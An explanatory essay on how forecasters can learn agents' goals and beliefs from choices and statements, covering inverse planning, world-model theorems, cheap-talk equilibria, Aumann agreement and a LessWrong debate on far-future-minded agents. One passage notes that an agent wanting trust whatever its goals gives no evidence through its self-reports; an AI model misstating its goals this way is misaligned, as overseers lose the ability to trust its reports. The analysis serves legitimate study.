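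This matters less for prediction than for finding out what somebody wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so nothing is left to predict. The commuter and his mirror image would make the same choice at every fare and every p. Their choices would differ if their decision rules changed but their values didn't, for example if each started using an app that competently pursued his goals. With v at 10 and p at 0.4, the app would choose a taxi for the ordinary commuter and the bus for his mirror image.

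In practice, a forecaster has seen only some of the agent's choices, so her predictions can be wrong if she doesn't know the agent's decision rule. The taxi rides also fit the maximin commuter with v = 10 and p = 0.2, who considers only worst cases. If the bus's chance of being late falls to 5%, the two commuters who maximise expected utility switch to it, but the maximin commuter keeps taking the taxi because the bus might still be late.

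Inverse planning allows for random slips, but that doesn't solve this problem, because many human mistakes are systematic. If someone keeps paying for a gym he never visits because he overestimates his willpower, a forecaster who assumes all errors are random will eventually conclude that he enjoys paying the fee. Yet people often agree about what others want and when others are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from behaviour alone. A forecaster needs to start with some assumptions like these, and they will probably work less well the less the agent resembles a human.

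### Varied settings and measured expectations

If the agent behaves optimally, one remedy is to observe it in many different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that optimal behaviour across a sufficiently wide class of environments identifies the agent's values, except for their scale and zero point, which don't affect any decision. As the taxi fares show, the environments have to differ in the right way.

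Manski's remedy was to measure expectations directly by asking people what probability they give to an event. If the commuter sincerely says that the bus is late one time in five, his taxi rides imply that his v is above 15. He will probably keep taking taxis when the company publishes its figures.

Even an observer who knows an agent's values may be unable to predict its actions in a setting that is new to both of them. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the observer knows what the agent wants, that it maximises expected utility, and that it has accurate beliefs about the effects of its actions in the setting where she has watched it.

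Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original setting, A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%. Of the patients, 40% have good blood pressure, and A works for all of these and B for half. Among the rest, each treatment works for a third. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that gives everybody good blood pressure. One causal model that fits all of this evidence implies that A will work for 80% of these patients and B for 20%. Another fits equally well and implies 40% for A and 80% for B. The observer can't tell which model the system believes, so she can't tell which treatment it will choose.

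Nobody has seen what happens to the other 60% of patients when a drug improves their blood pressure. The patients whose blood pressure was already good contribute 20 percentage points to A's lead in the whole population. The remaining patients could add up to 60 points to that lead or take up to 60 away, so A's advantage in the system's own estimate could be anywhere from −40 to +80 points. If more than two thirds of the original patients had had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, A would have stayed ahead even in the worst case and the observer could have ruled out B.

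Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the evidence rules out at least one of its options, and strongly predictable if it rules out all but one. Watching the agent in more settings narrows the range, while uncertainty about its values widens it. If the system pursues its own idea of recovery, and the observer knows only that this includes at least 90% of actual recoveries, the range grows to between −64 and +82 points. If the system learns that something about the patients has changed but has no information about how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice.

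### What success at many goals reveals

A forecaster can find out much more about an agent's beliefs if she can set its goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which does well at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. An observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

The method uses goals that the agent can achieve in either of two ways. Suppose somebody offers the commuter a prize so large that he cares about nothing else. He can win it by betting that the bus will be late at most r times in the next ten rides, or more than r times. If his p is 0.2, he thinks there is a 38% chance of at most one late bus and a 68% chance of at most two, so he switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r goes from 1 to 2. If his p is 0.4, he switches when r goes from 3 to 4.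 His v doesn't affect the bet, because the prize is the same either way. The observer can therefore use the value of r at which each commuter switches to distinguish the two whose taxi rides looked identical.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent can see which state it is in and doesn't randomise. The observer can give it any goal made up of at most n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, the observer's estimate of it satisfies

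$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.20 of the true value if the agent can handle goals of 10 steps, 0.06 for 100 steps and 0.02 for 1,000. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it keeps up the same relative success rate over long enough sequences. The theorem doesn't extend to agents that look only one step ahead, because they can choose perfectly by knowing only which action is most likely to succeed. Their choices therefore needn't reveal any of the probabilities.

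Real agents rarely meet these conditions. Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main condition, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always has at least half the best possible chance of winning, but its choices show nothing about what it knows.

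Cifuentes also proved a version for agents that can't fully see their environment, but this result relies on goals with no time limit and might fail if delay were penalised. For agents that don't randomise, he showed that simpler goals are enough. For example, the commuter could bet that the next bus will be late, or that the next k buses will all be on time. If p is 0.2, he prefers the second bet for any k up to 7, but if p is 0.4, he prefers it only for k = 1.

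Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers the agent's own probabilities, accurate or not, if its choices are good enough judged by its own model. The commuter's bets would reveal a p of 0.4 even if the bus were late only 20% of the time.

The method gives no information about v, however, and it works only if the agent really adopts the goals it is given. A forecaster who can only watch an agent pursue its own goals has the same problem as with the taxi rides. The main theorem also requires evidence that the agent succeeds, which is easy to collect for ten bus rides but can't be collected in time for a goal fifty years away.

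## Learning goals and beliefs from what an agent says

Learning an agent's goals by watching it can take years, and asking is much quicker. If the commuter says that punctuality is worth 10 to him and that the bus is late one time in five, the forecaster learns two numbers that she couldn't work out from months of taxi rides. But she can rely on them only if he is telling the truth, and whether he does depends partly on what he expects her to do with the answer.

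### Statements from an agent with something to gain

Suppose the forecaster is the commuter's employer and is setting his travel allowance. She wants it to equal v, the value he puts on arriving on time, but she knows only that v is between 0 and 20, with every value equally likely. He wants it to be v + 1. Economists call what he tells her about v cheap talk, because he can say anything without penalty, nothing he says binds him, and she can't check it.

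If she took his word for v, he would add 1 to it. She would expect that and subtract 1, so he would add 2, and so on. He can't credibly name an exact figure, even though they want nearly the same thing and she knows exactly how much their goals differ.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what such a speaker can still convey. They looked for equilibria, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In every equilibrium, the speaker in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. In the commuter's case, the most informative equilibrium has three intervals.

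| His v | What he says | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.67 | "low" | 1.33 |
| 2.67 to 9.33 | "medium" | 6 |
| 9.33 to 20 | "high" | 14.67 |

Each allowance is the midpoint of its interval, which is the employer's best guess after hearing the word. A commuter with a v of 9 would like 10, so he would exaggerate by 1 if he could. But the next word up, "high", would get him 14.67, which is further from 10 than the 6 he gets for "medium", so he tells the truth.

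The number of intervals follows from a short calculation. In the standard version, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out, each side loses the square of the distance between the action and its own ideal. Rescale v to run from 0 to 1, and let b be the gap between the two ideals, so that b is 0.05 here. A speaker whose v lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between them, so his ideal must be halfway between their midpoints. If three successive boundaries are at s, t and u, this means

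$$t + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s+t}{2} + \frac{t+u}{2}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad u - t = (t - s) + 4b$$

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If the first has length x, then N intervals have a total length of Nx + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since x has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

| Extra allowance he wants | b | Most intervals possible | Typical error in her estimate of v |
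|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 7 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 4.9 |
| 5 or more | 0.25 or more | 1 | 5.8 |

The errors are root mean squares on the original scale of 0 to 20. With a single interval, she learns nothing from what he says. This happens at a gap of only 5, even though they still agree that a commuter with a higher v should get a higher allowance. His words are also more precise when they go against his interest. With a gap of 1, "low" narrows v to a range less than 3 wide, while "high" leaves a range more than 10 wide.

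These are best cases because, according to lecture notes from Columbia University, if N intervals are possible, so is any smaller number, including one, where the listener ignores whatever the speaker says. But Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides would choose the equilibrium with the most intervals if they had to choose before the speaker learned the truth. In that equilibrium, the listener learns more from the speaker when their preferences are more similar.

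When one side's gain is always the other's loss, cheap talk helps neither side. It can also be uninformative when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. A job applicant who wants the job whether she plans to stay for five years or five months will say whatever gets her hired, so her claim that she plans to stay is no evidence that she will. Similarly, if an agent wants the forecaster to trust it regardless of what its goals are, its claims about its goals are no evidence of what they are.

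The model leaves out any reluctance to lie. A commuter who is uncomfortable exaggerating, or who expects his employer to find out later, will reveal more than the table suggests. Still, a forecaster who asks an agent about its values should first work out what the agent would like her to believe.

### Announced intentions

When a forecaster wants to know what an agent will do, the simplest question to ask is what it plans to do. This raises a separate problem, which Robert Aumann described in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). A story about builders can illustrate his example, a two-player game.

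Two builders can each prepare a joint bid for a large contract or take small jobs alone. If both prepare the bid, each earns 9. If both work alone, each earns 7. If only one prepares the bid, he earns 0, and the other earns 8 because he has less competition for the small jobs. Each builder should prepare the bid only if he is more than 7/8 sure that the other will.

Now one of them says, "I'll prepare the bid." If he means it, he wants the other to believe him, because he then earns 9 instead of 0. If he secretly plans to work alone, he still wants the other to believe him, because he then earns 8 instead of 7. He would say the same thing in both cases, so Aumann argued that his statement gives the other builder no information.

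In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin distinguished two properties that can make an announcement credible. An announcement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The builder's announcement is self-committing but not self-signalling. If the payoff of 8 were 6 instead, perhaps because the small jobs go better with two builders around, the announcement would be both. A builder who planned to work alone would then prefer the other to work alone too, and would have no reason to mislead him.

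So a forecaster has to know something about the speaker's values before she can learn much about his plans from his announcement. Even in Aumann's original game, though, Farrell and Rabin suspected that talking would help people reach the better outcome. Aumann's argument is most convincing when the speaker has decided what to do before he speaks. If he decides after speaking, and thinks the other builder believed him, he earns more by preparing the bid, so he has no plan to hide.

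An agent that can bind itself to its announcement avoids the problem entirely. If it can't, even an honest announcement can go out of date, and an agent with distant goals may revise its beliefs faster than it can report the changes.

### Honest speakers who disagree

Suppose the commuter has no reason to mislead the forecaster, but the two of them believe different things. If he tells her his p, she can use it in her forecast whether or not she agrees with it. But if honest conversation reliably brought people's beliefs together, she could discuss a question with him and then assume he had reached the same conclusion she did.

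Aumann gave a reason to expect this in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). His theorem has three main conditions. The two people must start with the same beliefs (a common prior) and update them by Bayes's rule. Their current estimates must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. If all three conditions hold, the two estimates are equal, even if neither person knows what evidence the other has.

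The proof is mostly an average over the smallest set of possibilities that, by common knowledge, contains the truth. Because her estimate is common knowledge, her information would lead her to the same estimate whichever possibility in the set were true, so her estimate must equal the average over the whole set. The same is true of his. They started with the same probabilities, so that average is the same for both of them and their estimates are equal.

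People who share only their estimates may still disagree after one exchange. Suppose somebody draws a ball numbered from 1 to 9, and a ticket wins if the number is 3 or 4. Ann learns whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns whether it is in 1–4, is in 5–8 or is 9. Each knows what kind of hint the other got. The number is 1.

Ann says that the chance of winning is 1/3. Ben has already ruled out 7, 8 and 9, so he learns nothing from this and says 1/2. Ann says 1/3 again, and this time Ben does learn something. If her hint had been 4–6, she would have learned from Ben's answer that the number was 4, and she would now be certain of a win. Ben can therefore rule out 4, and his estimate falls to 1/3.

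They can also agree without learning anything from each other. Suppose each of them sees one of two tossed coins and estimates the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2, so they agree at once, although together they have enough information to be certain. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats as open the question of when an estimate that two people agree on will be approximately correct.

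### How long agreement takes

If people had to exchange everything they know, a conversation could easily outlast them. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, suspected that this was why honest people go on disagreeing, and then proved that it wasn't. If two people with a common prior take turns to announce their current estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ they will be within ε of each other after a number of messages that satisfies

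$$\text{messages} \le \frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Two agents need at most 64 messages to bring their estimates within 0.25 of each other with a probability of 75%, and at most 1,000 to bring them within 0.1 with a probability of 90%. These limits don't depend on how much each agent knows, so they are the same for two experts as for two people who know one fact each. The agents can also send only "high", "low" or "medium" instead of exact numbers, although the limit in Aaronson's proof is then about 3,000 times as high.

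The limit exists because the estimates must stay between 0 and 1. Aaronson tracks the average of the squared estimate over everything that might be true. Each message raises this average by more than δε² while the two people are still likely to disagree by more than ε. The average can't exceed 1, so they must eventually stop being likely to disagree by that much.

Working out what the messages imply is much harder than exchanging them. To interpret an estimate of 1/3, Ben has to consider every hint that Ann might have received and what she would have said in each case. Aaronson designed a version of the exchange in which people with limited computing power can imitate perfect reasoners so well that nobody could tell the difference. The computation it requires doesn't depend on how much they know either, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is already about 262,000 for the undemanding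 target of 0.25 and 75%. He accepts that the procedure isn't practical.

The theory also makes a plainly false prediction about how most people argue. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If they share a prior and reason correctly, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average, rather than the 10% or 15% he might move to out of politeness. He may end up above or below 90%, depending on what else he knows, but she can't predict which. In real arguments, people can usually predict that the other person will hardly move.

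### When the starting points differ

Real people probably don't share a prior. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider using Aumann's theorem to settle disagreements within a group, but call the assumption of identical priors problematic. They add that making everyone's honest estimates common knowledge can be hard for the same reasons that sharing data can be hard.

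Aaronson came to a stronger conclusion. He blamed the common prior itself, because he had found that conversation length and computing power were weaker obstacles to agreement than he had expected. He argues that a Sunday school teacher is partly giving five-year-olds a prior, rather than just helping them update a prior over all possible religions that they share with every other child. Hanson argues that people who agree about where their priors came from should have the same prior. Aaronson replies that Alice can work out what she would believe if she had started from Bob's prior, but she may still not want to believe it.

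For example, suppose two people see the same evidence and agree that it is four times as likely if some claim is true as if it is false. If one person initially gave the claim a 50% probability and the other gave it 10%, the first moves to 80% and the second to about 31%. They can share all their evidence and still disagree, even though neither has made a mistake. But each can predict the other's new belief exactly if they know the other's initial probability.

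*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2025), by Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth, replaces the common prior with a condition that is easier to meet, which is that each side's estimates be calibrated. Roughly, when one side says 70%, the event must happen about 70% of the time, even counting only the occasions when the other side has just given a particular estimate. Under this condition they recover a limit like Aaronson's, and an ordinary machine-learning program can do the computation.

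This kind of calibration is realistic for recurring questions whose answers become known, such as whether the morning bus was late. Nobody can become calibrated this way about events fifty years away, because the feedback would arrive too late.

### Asking compared with imagining

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, tested whether asking somebody what he thinks helps a forecaster who already knows him well and can imagine his point of view. They studied 104 couples who had been together for 10 years on average. One partner predicted how much the other would agree with each of 20 opinion statements, on a seven-point scale.

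The researchers randomly assigned the predictors to five groups. One group could use any method they liked. Another spent five minutes imagining and writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's perspective. The other three groups spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements. One asked about all 20, one about the even-numbered statements, and one about the odd-numbered statements.

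| Method | Average error in points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method | 1.46 | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asking about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asking about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asking about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.60 | 14.80 |

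Predictors who asked about everything had an average error about half as large as those who imagined, and those who imagined did worse than those given no instructions. The predictors seemed unaware of these differences. Their average confidence, rated from 0 to 10, did not differ significantly among the five groups, and every group greatly overestimated how many answers it had got right.

Imagining another person's perspective also made people less accurate when the two weren't a couple. Eyal and colleagues ran 24 other experiments, in which people tried to recognise emotions from faces, spot fake smiles and lies, or guess what strangers and partners would like. Across all 25, telling people to take the other person's perspective lowered their accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but statistically clear effect. When the researchers described some of these tests to 336 other people,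 about two thirds expected perspective-taking to help.

The experiments show that telling people to consider another person's point of view more doesn't reliably make their predictions more accurate. They don't show that considering it is useless, because the control groups were also trying to work out what someone else thought. Eyal and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes people rely less on their own opinions without giving them anything more accurate to use instead. They cite a study by Hoch in which married people would have predicted their spouses better by assuming complete agreement.

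Unsurprisingly, people predict answers better when they have heard them a few minutes earlier. But the predictors still had to turn a spoken opinion into a number, and even those who had asked about every statement were exactly right less than half the time. The groups that asked about half of the statements improved only on that half, partly because the researchers had used statements with little connection to one another. A forecaster who asks about an agent's main goals may learn more about its other opinions.

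The partners also had little to gain by misleading each other. One statement in the questionnaire the researchers drew on was about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Someone filling in a psychologist's form has no reason to exaggerate that wish, but might well if the couple were deciding whether to go.

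## Agents that care about outcomes that are hard to forecast

Some agents base their choices mainly on what they expect to happen in the distant future. Their values may be easy to learn, since many of these people state them openly, but their choices also depend on beliefs that nobody can check for decades. A forecaster with no views about the year 2300 seems badly placed to predict someone who makes decisions with that year in mind.

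### An argument on LessWrong

People on LessWrong, a discussion website about rationality and artificial intelligence, argued about this in the comments on *Best career models for doing research?*, a thread that was open by early December 2010. One commenter said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, would be dangerous to people he disagreed with if he were powerful, partly because many people couldn't predict his moral judgements.

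The critic discounted the future, so nearly everything he cared about would happen soon. As he understood Yudkowsky, people in the far future mattered as much as people alive now and would greatly outnumber them, so nearly everything Yudkowsky cared about would happen late. Yudkowsky knew roughly how the critic forecast near events and could therefore predict him to some extent. The critic had little idea what Yudkowsky expected of the distant future, and so had little ability to predict him. He didn't think that such values were irrational, but he saw very little justification for modelling Yudkowsky as a rational agent. (He also thought that bargaining with such a person would be less useful.)

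One commenter replied that Yudkowsky's decisions, like the commuter's, depended on what he expected, not on what would happen. Anyone who knew his expectations could therefore predict him, even if those expectations were all wrong.

Another commenter, Tim Tyler, agreed that the far future was unpredictable but thought this tended to make it a "uniform grey" in decision theory. If the distant future looks the same whichever option an agent takes, it gives no reason to prefer one. Tyler wanted the critic to treat people like Yudkowsky as ordinary agents who discounted the future much less than he did. A further reply was that Yudkowsky's conduct didn't look random, since the previous ten years had included a lot of predictable fundraising and a lot of philosophising about the morality of machines.

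The critic answered that Yudkowsky's beliefs kept changing as he learned facts and reached new conclusions, and that neither of them would spend the time needed to keep the critic informed. The critic also denied that the future looked grey to people like Yudkowsky, who often justified their recommendations by consequences in the far future, sometimes in distant galaxies. Tyler thought this was partly rhetoric. He added that they believed the far future depended heavily on the next decade or so, which was the period they were really trying to influence.

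### Putting numbers on the argument

Nobody in the thread worked out how much the distant future would affect a forecast. The following model is an invented illustration of it.

A donor can fund either a clinic or a school. He and the forecaster agree that the clinic does 1 unit more good over the next few years. The donor also cares about the next few centuries, so he adds L, his estimate of the clinic's long-run value minus the school's. He funds the clinic if 1 + L is above zero.

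The forecaster knows all this except L. She has no idea which project it favours, so she treats it as normally distributed (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or spread, of s. Her probability that he funds the clinic is then

$$P(\text{clinic}) = P(L > -1) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean.

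| Spread of his long-run estimate, s | Chance that he funds the clinic |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 100 | 50.4% |

When s is 10, she can predict his choice only slightly better than chance, as the critic complains, even though she knows his values and decision rule and agrees with him about the near term. But if the clinic did 20 units more good in the next few years instead of 1, she could still be 98% confident that he would choose the clinic with s at 10.

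### Uncertainty that the agent shares

The spread in the table is the forecaster's uncertainty about the donor's estimate, which can be much smaller than her uncertainty about the distant future itself. Let D be the difference in distant value that will actually result. If the donor's estimate makes proper use of what he knows, the law of total variance splits the forecaster's uncertainty about D into two parts:

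$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \mathrm{Var}(L) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(D \mid \text{what he knows})\big]$$

Var(L) is s², the variation in what the donor expects. The other term is the uncertainty that remains after he has used all his information. He can't act on differences he can't foresee, so this term doesn't affect his choice, however large it is.

Suppose D has a standard deviation of 100, so the distant stakes are typically a hundred times the near-term difference. The forecast then depends on how much of this variation the donor can foresee.

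| Share of the variance in D that he can foresee | s | Chance that he funds the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 1 part in 40,000 | 0.5 | 98% |
| 1 part in 10,000 | 1 | 84% |
| 1 part in 100 | 10 | 54% |
| All | 100 | 50.4% |

The top row is Tyler's uniform grey, where the donor learns nothing about the distant future that would favour either project. However much he cares about that future, he chooses based on near-term effects, so the forecaster is certain of his choice. The critic is therefore wrong to infer from unpredictable outcomes alone that an agent is unpredictable.

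The other rows are more favourable to him. When the distant stakes are very large, a donor needs only a little foresight to become hard to predict. A donor who can foresee 1% of the variance still knows almost nothing about the future, but the forecaster's confidence falls from 100% to 54%. Her predictions get worse as the donor understands the distant future better, unless she understands it too.

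All this assumes that the donor knows how little he knows about the distant effects. Suppose his projection of them equals the true difference, D, plus random error so large that the projection accounts for only 1 part in 10,000 of the variance in D. He should divide the projection by 10,000 before using it. This makes s equal to 1 and gives an 84% chance that he funds the clinic, compared with an s of 10,000 and a 50% chance if he takes the projection at face value.

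Tyler and the critic may have been talking about different people. Tyler described how somebody should treat a future he can't foresee, while the critic described people who seemed confident about distant galaxies. Somebody who is overconfident about the distant future can be very hard to predict even if he knows almost nothing about it.

### What discounting does to the forecast

The critic said the only fix was for people like Yudkowsky to start discounting. This would work in the model if they discounted enough. Suppose D still has a spread of 100, the donor can foresee all of it, and it all arrives a hundred years from now. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, he multiplies D by 0.95^100, or about 0.006. His long-run estimate then has a spread of only 0.59, and the forecaster can give the clinic a 95% chance.

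| Annual discount factor | s after 100 years of discounting | Chance that he funds the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50.4% |
| 0.99 | 37 | 51% |
| 0.97 | 4.8 | 58% |
| 0.95 | 0.59 | 95% |
| 0.93 | 0.07 | Over 99.9% |

Predictability changes abruptly with the discount rate. An agent who discounts the future by 3% a year, Nordhaus's starting rate, gives the next century much less weight than Yudkowsky did, but is only slightly easier to predict in this example. At 7% a year, the distant future hardly matters to the agent.

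Yudkowsky rejected this kind of discounting. A commenter quoted him as saying that it would be like racial discrimination to treat clean water for a poor family in 2008 as 5% more important than clean water for a similar family in 2009. The critic replied that somebody deciding in 2007 should care 5% more about the 2008 family, if only because she would have another year to help the 2009 family. Tyler thought this was a practical reason to help the 2008 family first, but that it didn't make the 2009 family less valuable.

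A forecaster doesn't need to settle that dispute, because practical reasons can affect a choice in the same way as discounting. In the critic's own example, a man plays go in a coffee shop, gains 1 unit for each win and loses 1 for each defeat, and has a 5% chance of dying each year. His future games are worth 5% less for each year he has to wait, because he may not be alive to play them. Similarly, if the donor thinks that something has a 5% chance each year of wiping out his grant's effect, his s falls from 100 to 0.59 even though he values all centuries equally.

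The critic doubted that other kinds of uncertainty had this effect. In his second version of the story, the go player has a small stroke about twice a year, which turns 5% of his wins into losses, and a new insight about once a year, which turns 10% of his losses into wins. The critic suspected that this wouldn't justify discounting, but said he hadn't done the maths.

The maths supports Tyler. Suppose the player is deciding whether to take lessons that would raise his win rate from 60% to 64%. His decision depends on the gap between those rates. Each stroke reduces the gap by 5% and each insight reduces it by 10%, so after a year with two strokes and one insight, it is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 81%, of its original size. After ten years, the lessons add only about half a percentage point to his win rate. He will still win about half his games, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the lessons,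 so he should discount their benefits by about 19% a year.

This works because later events gradually erase the effects of what he did. It wouldn't work for an agent who thought a choice made now could have permanent effects, for example by preventing human extinction. By Tyler's own account, Yudkowsky and the others thought the far future depended on the next decade, which suggests they believed some effects would last.

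Tyler also argued that limited computing power makes agents short-sighted. A weak chess program examines only positions close to the current one, so it accepts sacrifices whose purpose becomes clear only later. The critic thought an agent short of computing power should make a rougher estimate of the whole future instead of ignoring everything past some point. If Tyler was right about how such agents behave, a forecaster can ignore outcomes beyond the agent's horizon. She should also expect her forecasts to get worse if the agent gets more computing power and looks further ahead.

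### Forecasters who share the agent's model

The forecaster can also reduce her uncertainty by working out the long-run estimate herself. If she knows that she shares the donor's values, evidence and model of the distant future, she can calculate L exactly, so the size of s no longer matters.

Partial agreement is less useful than it sounds. Suppose s is 10 and the forecaster's own estimate of L is correlated with the donor's. She allows for the error in her estimate, then predicts the project the donor seems more likely to choose.

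| Correlation between her estimate and his | How often she predicts his choice correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

To be right 90% of the time, she has to account for about nine tenths of the variance in his estimate. Two careful people who read different books about the next century probably won't agree nearly that closely. Ideal reasoners, at least, can bring their estimates together in a limited number of messages, but the critic was surely right that busy people won't have a long conversation before every decision.

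Past behaviour can also reveal L, as the reply about fundraising implied. Suppose the donor makes a similar choice every year, and his long-run estimate is the sum of two parts. One part comes from his general outlook and stays the same, and the other depends on the details of that year's projects. The forecaster knows neither part at first.

If the constant part has a spread of 10 and the yearly part a spread of 1, she gives the clinic a 54% chance in the first year. After many years she knows the constant part well and is right about 97% of the time on average. If the spreads are swapped, the first forecast is the same, but even a very long record raises her accuracy only to about 55%.

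A record like Yudkowsky's therefore helps only as far as his decisions came from a stable outlook. Ten years of fundraising for the same cause suggest that many of them did. But the critic was worried about judgements that might depend on subtle differences in the expected consequences of present acts. He spoke of people who believed that moving a donation from one charity to another could destroy galaxies. Somebody could reliably support one cause and still be unpredictable about which of two similar charities he would give to.

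### Beliefs that keep changing

The critic's best point was that Yudkowsky's beliefs changed over time. One commenter observed that everyone's beliefs change, and that Yudkowsky had at least documented his extensively at various times, which gave people something to extrapolate from. But a good reasoner's beliefs are hard to extrapolate.

*Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You* explains why. If someone can foresee that certain considerations will later persuade them, those considerations should persuade them now. Similarly, share prices in a busy market already reflect public knowledge, so a trader can't expect to profit reliably without knowing something that other traders don't.

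In terms of the model, the donor's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates he might hold later:

$$E[L_{\text{later}} \mid \text{what he knows now}] = L_{\text{now}}$$

An agent may be sure that it will change its mind a lot, but it can't expect to change it in a particular direction. A forecaster who knows only what the agent knows can't expect a particular direction either.

Suppose he honestly tells her that the clinic is ahead by 1 unit, counting both near and distant effects. Before he decides, he will read more, which will revise this figure by an amount with a mean of 0 and a spread of 2. He will switch to the school if the revision is below −1, which has a probability of 31%. So if she predicts the clinic, she should expect to be wrong nearly a third of the time, even though she knows his exact current estimate.

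The problem gets worse with time. If he typically revises the figure by 0.5 each month, and the revisions are independent, their combined spread grows with the square root of the number of months.

| Time since he gave his estimate | Combined spread of revisions | Chance that he now prefers the school |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5 | 2% |
| 4 months | 1 | 16% |
| 16 months | 2 | 31% |
| 5 years | 3.9 | 40% |

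If the clinic had been ahead by 10 units instead of 1, the chance of a reversal after five years would be under 1%. Old statements are therefore much better evidence about decisions the agent thought were clear than about decisions he thought were close.

These revisions limit how much uniform grey helps a forecaster. Uncertainty that the donor can't resolve doesn't affect his choice, but he may become able to resolve some of it before he chooses. A donor who now knows nothing about the long-run effects of clinics may read a study about them next month. An agent that cares about the distant future has a strong reason to look for such information, because so much depends on it. Anything the agent learns can make an earlier forecast of its actions obsolete.

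The forecaster can do better if she knows something that the donor doesn't. For example, if she has already read a study that comes out next month, she may be able to tell which way it will move him. She can also use his reasoning errors. If he always gives too much weight to the latest news, he will later drift back towards his old view, and she can predict the drift once she has noticed this habit. Changes of mind are hardest to foresee in a well-informed agent with no obvious biases.

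### When nobody can tell what the long-run effects will be

Philosophers have asked whether anyone can usefully estimate long-run effects. *The Cluelessness Objection* (Chappell, 2023) describes James Lenman's 2000 argument against consequentialism, the view that people ought to do whatever has the best consequences. Lenman argued that an act's long-term effects determine what a consequentialist ought to do, but that nobody has any idea what those effects will be. If so, consequentialists have no idea what they ought to do.

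In an example adapted from Lenman, a doctor many centuries ago saves the life of a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Ordinary acts can have equally large effects. Somebody who decides to drive to work delays other drivers by a few seconds, and they slightly delay others in turn. Eventually the delay changes when a couple conceive, so a different sperm fertilises the egg and a different person is born. That person's life changes the timing of further conceptions, and so on.

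Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, stresses that a very small initial difference can greatly change an act's consequences. In his deliberately exaggerated example, a man goes to the pub instead of helping an old lady across the street. If he walks in 17 milliseconds after a certain moment, the people born later as a result might be saints and geniuses, but if he walks in a millisecond after that, they might be moral monsters. Hájek concludes that there is no fact about how good the consequences of going to the pub would have been, because "going to the pub" doesn't specify the act precisely enough.

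In the cases described so far, an agent who cares about all these consequences still behaves predictably. Hilary Greaves, whose 2016 paper Chappell discusses, calls these cases of simple cluelessness. Saving a stranger's life may cause a genocide thousands of years from now or prevent one, and there is no reason to think either more likely. Greaves argues that equal probabilities are clearly warranted here, even if a general rule of treating all unknown possibilities as equally likely would run into trouble. The possible harms and benefits cancel out in the agent's expectations, so L is zero and the agent's choice depends on the near-term difference.

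If the true long-run difference between the clinic and the school has a spread of 1,000 units, the chance that the clinic turns out better overall is only 50.04%. The forecaster can still be certain that the donor will fund the clinic, even though she has almost no idea whether he will be glad he did.

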